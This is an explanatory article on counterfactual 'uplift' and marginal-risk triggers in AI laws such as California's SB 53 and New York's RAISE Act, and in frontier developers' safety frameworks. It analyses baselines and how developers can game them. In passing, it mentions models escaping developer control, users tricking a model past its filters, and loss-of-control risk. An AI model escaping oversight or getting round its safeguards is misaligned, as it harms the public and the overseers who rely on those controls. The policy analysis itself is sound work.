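# Counterfactual triggers in AI rules: regulating by what a system displaces or causes

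## What a counterfactual trigger is

A counterfactual trigger is a condition in a rule that holds only if an outcome differs from what would have happened without the AI system. A tax on firms that replace workers with AI contains one if it applies only to jobs that would otherwise have survived. A company's promise to withhold any model that would let amateurs build a weapon they could not otherwise build contains one too. Legislators, AI developers and courts use such conditions under various names, including "substantial factor", "material contribution" and "uplift". All of them are difficult to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened without the system.

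A rule that applies to only some firms needs a trigger, the condition that makes it apply. Most triggers are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and puts whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny. American law has many thresholds. Banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, and businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties. An accountant can look up either figure without considering what the bank or business has changed.

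### Four kinds of trigger

Rules about AI use four kinds of trigger, and only one of them is counterfactual.

A compute threshold depends on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced AI, notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

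A capability threshold depends on what a model can do in tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes such thresholds as levels of performance that trigger specific safety measures, and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contain them. In principle, a capability threshold does not depend on what people could already do without the model, but in practice the wording is often less clear. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticizes many of these thresholds for referring to increasing human capabilities without specifying whether the humans in the comparison already have AI help.

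*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that contains a counterfactual trigger in the strict sense. The developer commits to stopping work on a model if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios the framework lists and no mitigation can prevent it. A model that can help with such a scenario does not meet the condition if people could carry out the scenario without the model.

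An aggregate trigger depends on a public statistic, regardless of what caused it to change. In August 2026 three House Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which would tax large AI companies on the tokens they sell (the small units of data that models process) or on their AI revenue, whichever yields more. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the rates start at 2% and 3% while unemployment is 5% or less and rise as unemployment does. The tax would pay for a public jobs programme, and according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the rising rate lets the programme grow with the need for jobs. A recession that began with an oil shock would also raise the rate, although a sponsor of the bill, in remarks carried by TaxProf Blog, described the tax as ramping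 up if AI starts to cause significant job loss.

Unemployment insurance already works this way. The Hawaii Department of Labor explains that states must pay 13 extra weeks of benefits when the insured unemployment rate has averaged at least 5% over 13 weeks and is 120% of its average for the same weeks in the two previous years. The comparison with earlier years shows that unemployment has worsened, but not why. That is usually enough for a benefit scheme, because laid-off workers have to pay rent whatever the cause.

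Real laws mix these kinds. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, puts its main duties on developers above a compute threshold who also had more than $500 million in revenue, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Those developers must then assess catastrophic risks to which a model would "materially contribute", which is a question about effects. The EU's AI Act also lets the regulator consider a model's reach, for example whether it has 10,000 registered business users. Reach is easy to confuse with effect, but a model with millions of users changes little if they would all otherwise have used a rival just like it.

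### Two outcomes, of which one is visible

Statisticians have a standard notation for such effects. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986), which builds on work by Donald Rubin, gives each unit of study (a person, a household, a plot of land) two potential outcomes. For an AI system, Y(1) is the outcome the unit would have with the system, and Y(0) is the outcome it would have without it. The system's effect on that unit is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0).

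Suppose a call centre installs a chatbot in January and employs 80 people in December. Y(1), the number employed with the chatbot, is 80. If the centre would have employed 95 people without the chatbot, the effect is a loss of 15 jobs. If it was losing clients and would have shrunk to 80 anyway, the effect is zero, even though the payroll records are the same in both cases.

Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. We can never observe both outcomes for the same unit, so we can never observe the effect. The problem applies to a firm that either adopted the system this year or did not, and to a worker who was either replaced or kept on. It also applies to an attacker who used a model, because we cannot observe the same person attempting the same attack on the same day without it.

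Holland described two ways round the problem. The first is to assume that the unit is stable. Someone who flicks a light switch feels sure of having caused the light, because the room was dark a moment before and nothing else was going on. A laboratory instrument may be steady enough for that reasoning, but a company in a changing market seldom is. The second is to estimate an average effect across a group, by exposing some members to the cause, leaving others unexposed, and comparing the two sets. Both depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test. Averages suit a rule about a class of cases ("models of this type raise the success rate of novices") but give much weaker support to a rule about one case ("this firm dismissed this worker because of AI").

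### Five choices inside the rule

In general form, a counterfactual trigger reads:

*An obligation applies if the estimated value of Y(1) − Y(0) exceeds m.*

Here m is the materiality threshold, the size an effect must reach before the rule applies. Where Y is something people want to keep, such as employment, the rule applies when Y falls by more than m. Before anyone can apply the rule, its drafters have to settle the outcome, the baseline, the unit, the materiality threshold, and who must prove the effect.

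"Harm from AI" is too vague to serve as Y. Y could be deaths, successful break-ins, filled posts or scores on a laboratory task, and these can give different answers about the same system. Even specialists disagree over what to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* found that the research organisation RAND uses "uplift" for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt. OpenAI rarely uses the word, but has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another, without comparing human performance. Choosing an outcome is also partly a policy decision, as when a rule counts dismissals but ignores cuts in hours. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, warns that risk regulation works best on harms that are easy to quantify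 and can disguise policy decisions as technical ones.

The baseline is the situation without the system, which can be defined in several ways because a person who lacks the model may still have a search engine, last year's model, a competitor's model or a helpful colleague. As Holland put it, the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. AI developers often use marginal risk, the risk a model adds over a stated baseline, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that they do not share a baseline. A developer can therefore truthfully report that a dangerous model adds almost no risk by comparing it with an equally dangerous model already on sale.

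The unit is the thing whose two outcomes the rule compares, such as a model, a firm, an occupation or a whole economy. Suppose an insurer replaces 40 claims clerks with software and grows enough on the savings to hire 25 salespeople, while a rival hires ten of the clerks into new jobs. The loss is 40 jobs among the insurer's clerks, 15 for the insurer as a whole, and 5 for the two firms together. If m is 20 jobs, the rule applies when the unit is the occupation within the firm, but not when it is the firm.

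A rule's drafters also have to decide how large m should be. As *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes, most risks vary continuously while thresholds draw sharp lines, so any value of m will separate cases that are nearly alike. Legislators often use an adjective instead of a number. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a "substantial factor", and somebody will have to decide whether that phrase covers 100 job cuts made partly because of AI and partly because of poor sales.

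Since Y(0) is always an estimate, the burden of proof can decide the case. Unclear evidence hurts the regulator if it has to show that jobs would have survived, and the firm if it has to show that they would have gone anyway. The uncertainty is substantial. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief on six federal bills, treats it as an open question whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Letting firms judge for themselves whether a rule applies has also caused problems. The California working group points to an earlier New York policy on AI that did this and led to widespread "null compliance", in which firms made no disclosure and outsiders could not tell whether the rule had applied to them.

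### Difference and ratio

How a model's effect is calculated can matter a great deal. In a small experiment, researchers give 200 people the same task and let a random half of them use a model. Ten of the 100 people without the model succeed, compared with 25 of the 100 with it. The success rate is 15 percentage points higher with the model, or 2.5 times as high.

Neither figure shows which people the model helped. The result fits a model that turned 15 failures in every hundred into successes and harmed nobody. It also fits a model that turned 25 failures into successes but caused all ten people who would have succeeded alone to fail. The average effect is 15 percentage points in both cases, so a rule based on the average would not distinguish them.

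Now take two versions of a rule. One applies if the difference exceeds 5 points, the other if the ratio exceeds 2.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference | Ratio | "Difference above 5 points" | "Ratio above 2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15 points | 2.5 | applies | applies |
| 60% | 75% | 15 points | 1.25 | applies | does not apply |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 points | 10 | does not apply | applies |

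The bottom row is hard to handle because the worst harms are rare. The model makes success ten times more likely, but raises the rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If 10,000 people attempt the task, that means ten successes instead of one. The nine extra successes would be a nuisance if each were a forged concert ticket, but a catastrophe if each were the release of a pathogen. The expected extra harm is the difference in success rates multiplied by the number of attempts and the damage each success does. A rule based on the difference can therefore work for rare disasters, but only if m is tiny. A 5-point threshold suited to more common harms would miss them all.

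A ratio needs no such adjustment, but it is unreliable when success rates are low. If one person in a hundred succeeds without the model and three in a hundred succeed with it, the ratio is 3. One more lucky success in the group without the model would lower it to 1.5. If nobody in that group succeeds, the ratio can't be computed, even though "uniquely enable" describes that very situation.

### Why lawmakers want such triggers

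The argument for a counterfactual trigger is that it targets the harm itself, although a compute threshold leaves less to settle. The California working group recommends, as a default, thresholds that match the purpose of the rule. It finds that training compute predicts risk poorly because it doesn't account for how a model spreads through the economy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that can fail. A small voice-cloning program, for instance, may take little compute to train and still let its users attempt frauds that were impossible for them before.

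Such a trigger also exempts systems that do no harm. The developer with the "uniquely enable" rule argues that a capability alone can make a model look riskier than it is, and that a rule about outcomes avoids holding back models that pose no catastrophic risk and could bring large benefits. The argument is reasonable, but the company has an interest in releasing models, and the argument holds only to the extent that someone can estimate the effect. The California working group calls thresholds based on risk evaluations and downstream impact promising, but adds that developers may lack information about impact, especially once they have published a model for anyone to download.

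In labour policy, counterfactual triggers also appeal because they make whoever caused the loss pay for it. New York state senator Hinchey told the National Law Review that one bill was originally going to tax businesses that displaced workers with AI and use the revenue to cover the gap they had created. The sponsors took the tax out because they had no clear answer about where the money would go. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who worked on the revisions, also objected to the principle, arguing that companies should not pay a penalty for adopting technology that makes them more productive. Better measurement would not answer that objection, because someone can accept that a firm's software caused 40 people to lose their jobs and still deny that the firm owes anything for it.

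### Before release and after the event

A rule's trigger can apply before anyone uses a system or after something has gone wrong. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) classifies licensing and compulsory testing before release as preventive, and incident reports and takedown orders as responsive. Liability is partly both, since it compensates victims and the prospect of paying makes companies more careful.

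The time at which a counterfactual trigger is assessed determines which outcomes are unknown. Before release, Y(1) and Y(0) both lie in the future. A developer can run a trial on volunteers, as in the example above, but must then extrapolate from the volunteers to real attackers or real workplaces. After the event, such as an attack or a firm closing a department, Y(1) is known and only Y(0) must be reconstructed. However, it must be reconstructed for one particular case, where averages help least.

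Timing also limits what a rule can require. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can test capabilities only once the model exists and learn its effects on the world only after deployment. The California working group concludes that a government can hardly require a developer to take care over training data if the developer learns only after deployment that the rule applied.

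Curl and Rozenshtein favour prevention for harms that are irreversible or very fast, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, but note that it requires lawmakers to predict the harm and may lead them to write the rule too broadly. Waiting lets lawmakers learn from what happens, but it means that victims, rather than developers, bear the first losses. Developers who must comply before release typically pass the cost on to customers. Victims must seek compensation through a slow and uncertain legal process and, unless the rule shifts the burden of proof, show what would have happened to them without the system.

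## Harm and uplift tests in frontier AI laws and company frameworks

*California SB 53* (2025) includes a counterfactual trigger in its definition of "catastrophic risk", which applies both before a model's release and after harm occurs. Large developers must publish their methods for assessing that risk and summarise the results when they release a new frontier model. If the risk leads to actual harm, a developer must report it to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. New York has since adopted a very similar definition, and AI companies' own safety frameworks contain comparable tests that are worded differently.

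### What California's law compares

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

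The law does not define "materially contribute", and the phrase is looser than a strict but-for test, under which something is a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Suppose a group that could carry out a deadly attack without help uses a model and saves a month of work. The model is not a but-for cause of the deaths, yet many people would call its help a material contribution. Others would say that help which made no difference to the outcome was not material, and the text supports either reading.

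The figures of 50 people and $1 billion measure the total harm rather than the model's share of it, so they aren't enough to decide whether a case meets the law's test. If attackers would have injured 60 people without a model and injure 62 with one, the total is above the limit, but the model added two injuries. The law doesn't set a minimum for how much harm the model must add.

One of the law's exclusions is counterfactual. A risk does not count if it comes from information that the public could obtain "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The baseline is therefore someone who has every public website, textbook and journal but no foundation model. A developer cannot excuse its model by pointing to a rival's that gives the same answers, even a small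 free one, because the definition of a foundation model has no minimum size.

This baseline has no date, so it shifts whenever somebody publishes something new. If a user posts a model's answer on a public website, lawyers could argue over whether the source is the website or the model. The exclusion also applies only to information, so the public availability of hacking manuals makes little difference when a model breaks into a computer network by itself.

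Legislators added the exclusion while they were considering the bill. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists it among the changes that narrowed the text to address opponents' concerns. Other changes removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Another exclusion covers harm that a model caused in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. The main definition already requires a material contribution, so the exclusion mostly restates that requirement for models combined with other software. If a criminal's program breaks into a bank by conventional means and uses a model only to translate the ransom note, the model's developer has a good argument that the exclusion applies.

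SB 53 leaves the first judgement to the developer. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but they choose those thresholds themselves. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about the risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that wrongly, but reasonably and in good faith, announces that its model adds nothing to public knowledge has not broken that rule.

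### From SB 1047 to New York's RAISE Act

California's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, applied to critical harms "caused or materially enabled" by an AI model. It too had an exclusion for information that people could reasonably find elsewhere. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, but the phrase "caused or materially enabled" reappeared in New York legislation the next year.

*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the original version of New York's law, applied the phrase "materially enabled" to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. "Enabled" is closer to a counterfactual than "contributed", since enabling people to do something implies that they could not do it before. "Materially" makes the test less clear, because it could also cover making an already possible task much easier. The original act had no exclusion for public information.

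It had a separate test for harm inflicted by a person using the model. Such harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The prevention requirement changes the baseline from no model at all to the same model with better safeguards. If a user tricks a model into giving dangerous help that an available filter would have stopped, the requirement is satisfied. If no safeguard could have stopped it, then on a literal reading the harm does not count, however much the model helped, which would favour the models that are hardest to make safe.

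These definitions mattered a lot because the original act also prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the final version in March 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the final version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's definition of catastrophic risk. The final version uses "materially contribute", lowers the casualty threshold to more than 50, and excludes risk from the release of information that is otherwise publicly available.

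The new wording is broader and could cover more cases, because a model can contribute to an attack without enabling it. But the consequences became lighter. The duties that Wiley Rein describes mostly concern publishing safety frameworks, following them and reporting incidents, and the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The wording may spread, because Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with California's in its proposal for regulating AI.

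### Company frameworks

SB 53 leaves developers to set the thresholds in their own frameworks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published frameworks, nine of which included capability thresholds. Many of these thresholds depend on uplift. Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have revised their frameworks in 2026.

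#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most openly counterfactual wording. A model reaches its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. The baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Because that date is fixed, a new model that is only slightly better than last year's may still rate as far more useful than anything a novice had in 2021.

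OpenAI uses a similar comparison to decide which dangers to track. The outcome must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not achieve it at the same scale and cost with existing tools and without frontier AI. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline moves to 2024. A model reaches the High level if its effect, compared with that year, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

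Some of the thresholds don't compare what people could do with and without the model. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. It based this conclusion on tests and expert assessments, and the threshold did not require it to estimate what hackers would have managed without Astra.

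OpenAI's 2025 framework remains in use. In a separate May 2026 document about its legal duties in California and Europe, the company described the 2025 framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures uplift by expected harm, while OpenAI measures it by success at a task. A model reaches the threshold for weapons if the uplift it gives attackers with low to medium resources results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines the baseline as a world without generative AI. Expected harm is more relevant than a test score but much harder to estimate, and the framework does not quantify "severe".

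The baseline changes when the company decides whether to release a model that has reached the threshold, because the company may then take rivals' public models into account. A model can therefore reach the threshold under the first baseline and still be released because of the second.

#### Anthropic

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets different thresholds for known and novel weapons. For known chemical and biological weapons, the threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them, but the policy gives no baseline for this help. For novel weapons, a model reaches the threshold if it lets a well-funded team do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes suggest that "otherwise" means in a world where the best AI models are those of 2023,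 and that there might be hundreds of these specialists.

In its July revision of the policy, Anthropic considered and rejected a counterfactual trigger for the automated research threshold. One way to reach the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, with automation plausibly causing much of the increase. Anthropic decided not to count a case in which progress is steady or slowing but would be dramatically slower without AI tools, because the steady trend might continue and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration.

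In the policy's example, computing power and better algorithms together give an effective scale-up of 9 times a year. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one, for a scale-up of about 81 times. Now suppose that easy discoveries have run out, so that researchers would manage only 3 times a year without AI tools and 9 times a year with them. The tools have doubled the speed of progress compared with what would have happened without them, but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than it used to be.

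Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves SB 53's definition to separate compliance documents, so the company can apply two different tests to the same model.

#### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

The strict "uniquely enable" condition quoted earlier comes from Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, which Meta has since replaced. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the revised version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in April. The new test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to carrying out a catastrophic scenario.

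*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had criticised Meta's old wording, "uniquely", for defining risk relative to existing capabilities rather than by absolute harm. The new wording, "substantially", can cover a scenario that attackers could already carry out by other means. But it leaves more to Meta's judgement because, unlike "uniquely", it is a matter of degree.

According to METR, Microsoft rates a model "Low" for weapons if it refuses to answer or gives only information that is already public, and "High" if it gives "meaningful uplift" to an expert working on a novel threat or to a moderately skilled person working on a known one. Amazon's threshold is "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. An AI model that anyone can use is arguably a publicly available tool, so Amazon's baseline could include rival models that SB 53 would leave out.

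### Which choices the texts settle

A counterfactual trigger involves five choices. In all of these texts, the unit is a single model or one developer's work with it. On proof, the companies judge for themselves whether they have reached their own thresholds. The state laws also start with the developer's assessment, but the attorney general can take a developer to court. The texts differ on the outcome, the baseline and the materiality threshold, as the wording of the main thresholds shows.

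| Text | Outcome | Baseline | Materiality threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | For information, public sources other than foundation models; otherwise open | Open ("materially") |
| RAISE Act, original | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | For harm by a model's users, a safer design; otherwise open | Open ("materially", "substantial") |
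| RAISE Act, final | As in SB 53 | For information, what is otherwise public; otherwise open | Open ("materially") |
| OpenAI, known biological and chemical threats | Novices create a threat | Tools of 2021 | Open ("meaningful") |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | Expected harm | No generative AI | Open ("severe scale") |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic training make and use a weapon | Open | Open ("significantly") |
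| Anthropic, novel weapons | A funded team designs and deploys a weapon | AI models of 2023, as an example | Partly settled: replaces a rare specialist |
| Meta, 2026 | Someone carries out a catastrophic scenario | Open | Open ("substantially") |
| Microsoft, "High" for weapons | Experts or moderately skilled people develop a threat | Open, though "Low" refers to public information | Open ("meaningful") |
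| Amazon, weapons | Non-experts produce and use a weapon | Other public research and tools | Open ("material") |

### Adjectives in place of numbers

Almost every entry in the last column is an adjective or adverb. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve published frameworks on whether their risk thresholds had numbers. Eight scored 10% or less, and a score of 10% means the framework barely acknowledges the criterion. The paper gives "meaningful uplift" as an example of a vague term, because companies use it without specifying what counts as meaningful. Amazon's "material uplift" has the same weakness.

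The main exception in the review was OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improving AI. A model meets it if, for several months, it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The review covered an older version of Anthropic's policy, but the current one also gives a number, a doubling of progress. Companies give numbers for the speed of their own research, which they can observe, but not for how much a model must help an attacker.

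Companies have given reasons for the vagueness. In a framework that METR quotes, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as flexible while people are still learning how to assess these risks. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The reviewers took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them, and accept that low scores may be natural in a young field.

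Still, the missing numbers make the commitments hard to check. If a model raised novices' success rate from 10% to 25%, as in the earlier example, one company could call the increase meaningful and add safeguards, while another could call it modest and release the model, without either clearly breaking its own rule.

### A test case: public facts, newly assembled

Suppose that all the facts needed to make a known weapon are public but scattered across forty documents in several specialised fields. A novice would not know which facts matter or how they fit together. A model gathers them into usable guidance. In a trial with a harmless substitute task, 2 of 100 novices succeed with a search engine and 20 of 100 with the model.

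SB 53's exclusion applies if "information" means each separate fact, because everything the model provided was already public. It does not apply if the word means the guidance as a whole, because no public source had that "in a substantially similar form". The second reading fits the wording better, since forty scattered documents are not similar in form to a single set of instructions. Even under that reading, the developer would have to consider whether the model could materially contribute to harm on the scale the law requires.

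The public availability of the facts matters much less under OpenAI's test, which concerns what novices can do with the tools of 2021. Those tools would have let them find any of the documents that existed then. If the search engine in the trial is a fair substitute for those tools, the model adds 18 successes per hundred people, and the remaining dispute is whether that is "meaningful". If somebody later published equivalent guidance on an ordinary website, SB 53's exclusion might begin to apply, while OpenAI's baseline would stay in 2021.

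Under Microsoft's levels, as METR quotes them, the model could be rated either "Low" or "Critical". It fits the description of "Low" because it responds with information that is already public. But it also appears to significantly lower the barriers for a low-skilled person seeking a known weapon, which is part of the description of "Critical". Using the highest level that fits would resolve the conflict in favour of caution, but a model could then receive a high rating even if all the information it provided was already public.

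## Choosing the baseline, and how baselines are gamed

The same test result can show a large effect or none, depending on the baseline. Suppose 30 out of 100 novices complete a test task with help from a new model. The developer could compare that result with any of these hypothetical baselines:

| Baseline | Success rate | Effect of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 10% | 20 points |
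| Novices with the tools of 2023 | 14% | 16 points |
| Novices with the developer's previous model | 27% | 3 points |
| Novices with a competitor's model | 31% | −1 point |
| Experts working alone | 80% | −50 points |

If the materiality threshold is 5 points, the model exceeds it against the first two baselines and falls short against the rest.

### Five baselines in use

A baseline without AI can change over time, unlike one fixed in a past year. Google DeepMind's baseline, a world without generative AI, changes when search engines improve or biologists publish a new method. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at the tools of 2021, so any help that a novice gets from newer websites counts as part of the model's effect.

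Comparing a model with the developer's previous one shows what a release changes, and the developer already has the older model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), gives the example of British government testers who evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A competitor's model is a better guide to what an attacker could get elsewhere, but the developer usually knows much less about it.

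Human performance is a different sort of baseline because it compares the model's own work with a person's. It suits systems that will take over an existing process. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MARIA* that an organisation often cannot score either the old process or the new system against correct answers, because outcomes arrive late or checking them costs too much. They propose measuring the difference between the two instead. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. But the human baseline can mislead when the worry is misuse, because a model that knows less than a virologist may still greatly help a novice who has no virologist to ask.

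Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, sort baselines by whether they include modern AI. A pre-AI baseline leaves it out, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies did not consistently specify which kind of baseline they used. In the table above, the effect is either 20 points or −1, depending on the kind of baseline.

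### The case for marginal risk

The main argument for assessing marginal risk is that, without a baseline, a developer would have to answer for every dangerous fact its model can state, including facts anyone can find with a search engine. Williams and colleagues associate the idea's spread in AI policy with several works, the earliest being *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) by Kapoor, Bommasani and others. Developers have since adopted it. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) recommends safety frameworks especially for models that increase risk, and not for those that work only about as well as existing tools such as search engines.

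Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little data for estimating the total risk that a model will cause one, but a comparison can still be informative when both totals are uncertain. Williams and colleagues criticise some uses of marginal risk, but they accept this point and call the approach sensible in general.

Critics mostly object to post-AI baselines. Alaga and Chen warn that each new model may look incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. A regulator can treat a search engine as a fixed part of the world, but a rival's model comes from the same industry as the new one, and the regulator could restrict both. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They acknowledge that biologists sometimes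 reason this way about viruses that several laboratories already hold, but those laboratories work under strict oversight.

A post-AI baseline also makes each addition look smaller as the total risk grows. If four companies each have an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster that can happen only once, the first adds 20 percentage points of risk. The second adds 16, because in a fifth of cases the disaster would have happened anyway. The third adds 12.8 and the fourth 10.2, for a total of 59%. A rule with a threshold of 15 points would apply to the first two companies and exempt the last two, although all four are equally reckless.

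### How small steps add up

The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for a series of small increases, none of which crosses a threshold. Suppose a developer releases six models, each of which raises novices' success rate by another 2 points, and a rule applies to increases of more than 5 points. If the baseline is the previous model, no release triggers the rule, although the success rate rises by 12 points in all. If the baseline is fixed before the first release, the third release triggers the rule because the total increase has reached 6 points.

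A developer could exploit the moving baseline by splitting a 6-point improvement into three releases. The rule can also weaken when no one is trying to evade it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) noted that advances in reasoning allow more frequent improvements, sometimes without a major new training run. More frequent releases tend to bring smaller improvements. Six companies could together produce the same 12-point rise if each compared its model with the best one already on the market.

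Lowering the threshold to 1 point would not help much, because the developer could make its steps even smaller and few experiments can detect an effect of 1 point. Keeping a running total of the increases would work, but that amounts to using a fixed baseline.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Some companies also use competitors' models as a baseline when deciding how well to protect their own. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

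OpenAI's clause has the clearest conditions. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that the situation has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

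Anthropic's clause has become broader over time. The 2023 version of its policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. From October 2024, it could consider doing so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) explains that the policy before February 2026 started from strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could reduce if its rivals did not match them. The new policy starts from weaker future safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The company kept the safeguards it already had.

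Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds some checks. If the company finds that the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve it.

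The companies argue that one developer's caution achieves little if others are careless. OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected model limits how far OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce risk. Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which a developer that pauses alone lets the least careful companies set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research. Cost may also matter, since Williams and colleagues observe that safeguards are expensive and slow to build, although none of the frameworks gives that as a reason.

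#### What a company would have to verify

The argument depends on facts about rivals that are hard to establish. Williams and colleagues list three things that a company would have to verify before relaxing its safeguards:

1. The rival's model has crossed the capability threshold. Companies struggle to determine this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections, it had not yet established whether the model needed them.
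2. The rival lacks equivalent safeguards. Companies keep some of their safeguards secret, and using a model does not reveal all of them.
3. Weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. In the case of misuse, this requires that attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together.

Williams and colleagues think the first two of these conditions for misuse are questionable and the last is unlikely to hold. An attacker may use the best-known model even if a more dangerous one is available.

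Some risks also grow with the number of users. Suppose a rival's chatbot gives seriously harmful health advice to 1 in 100,000 of its 10 million users each year, while a more careful company's chatbot does so to 1 in a million of its 40 million users. Together they harm 140 people a year. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards to the rival's level, its total rises from 40 to 400, and the combined total rises to 500. The rival's chatbot was already available, but the careful company's users were not using it. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out such a change, if the company counts these harms. Its promise to stay safer than the rival would not be enough, because a chatbot only slightly safer than the rival's would still harm nearly 400 people.

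The risk of losing control of an AI system can also add up across models. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of causing a loss of control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

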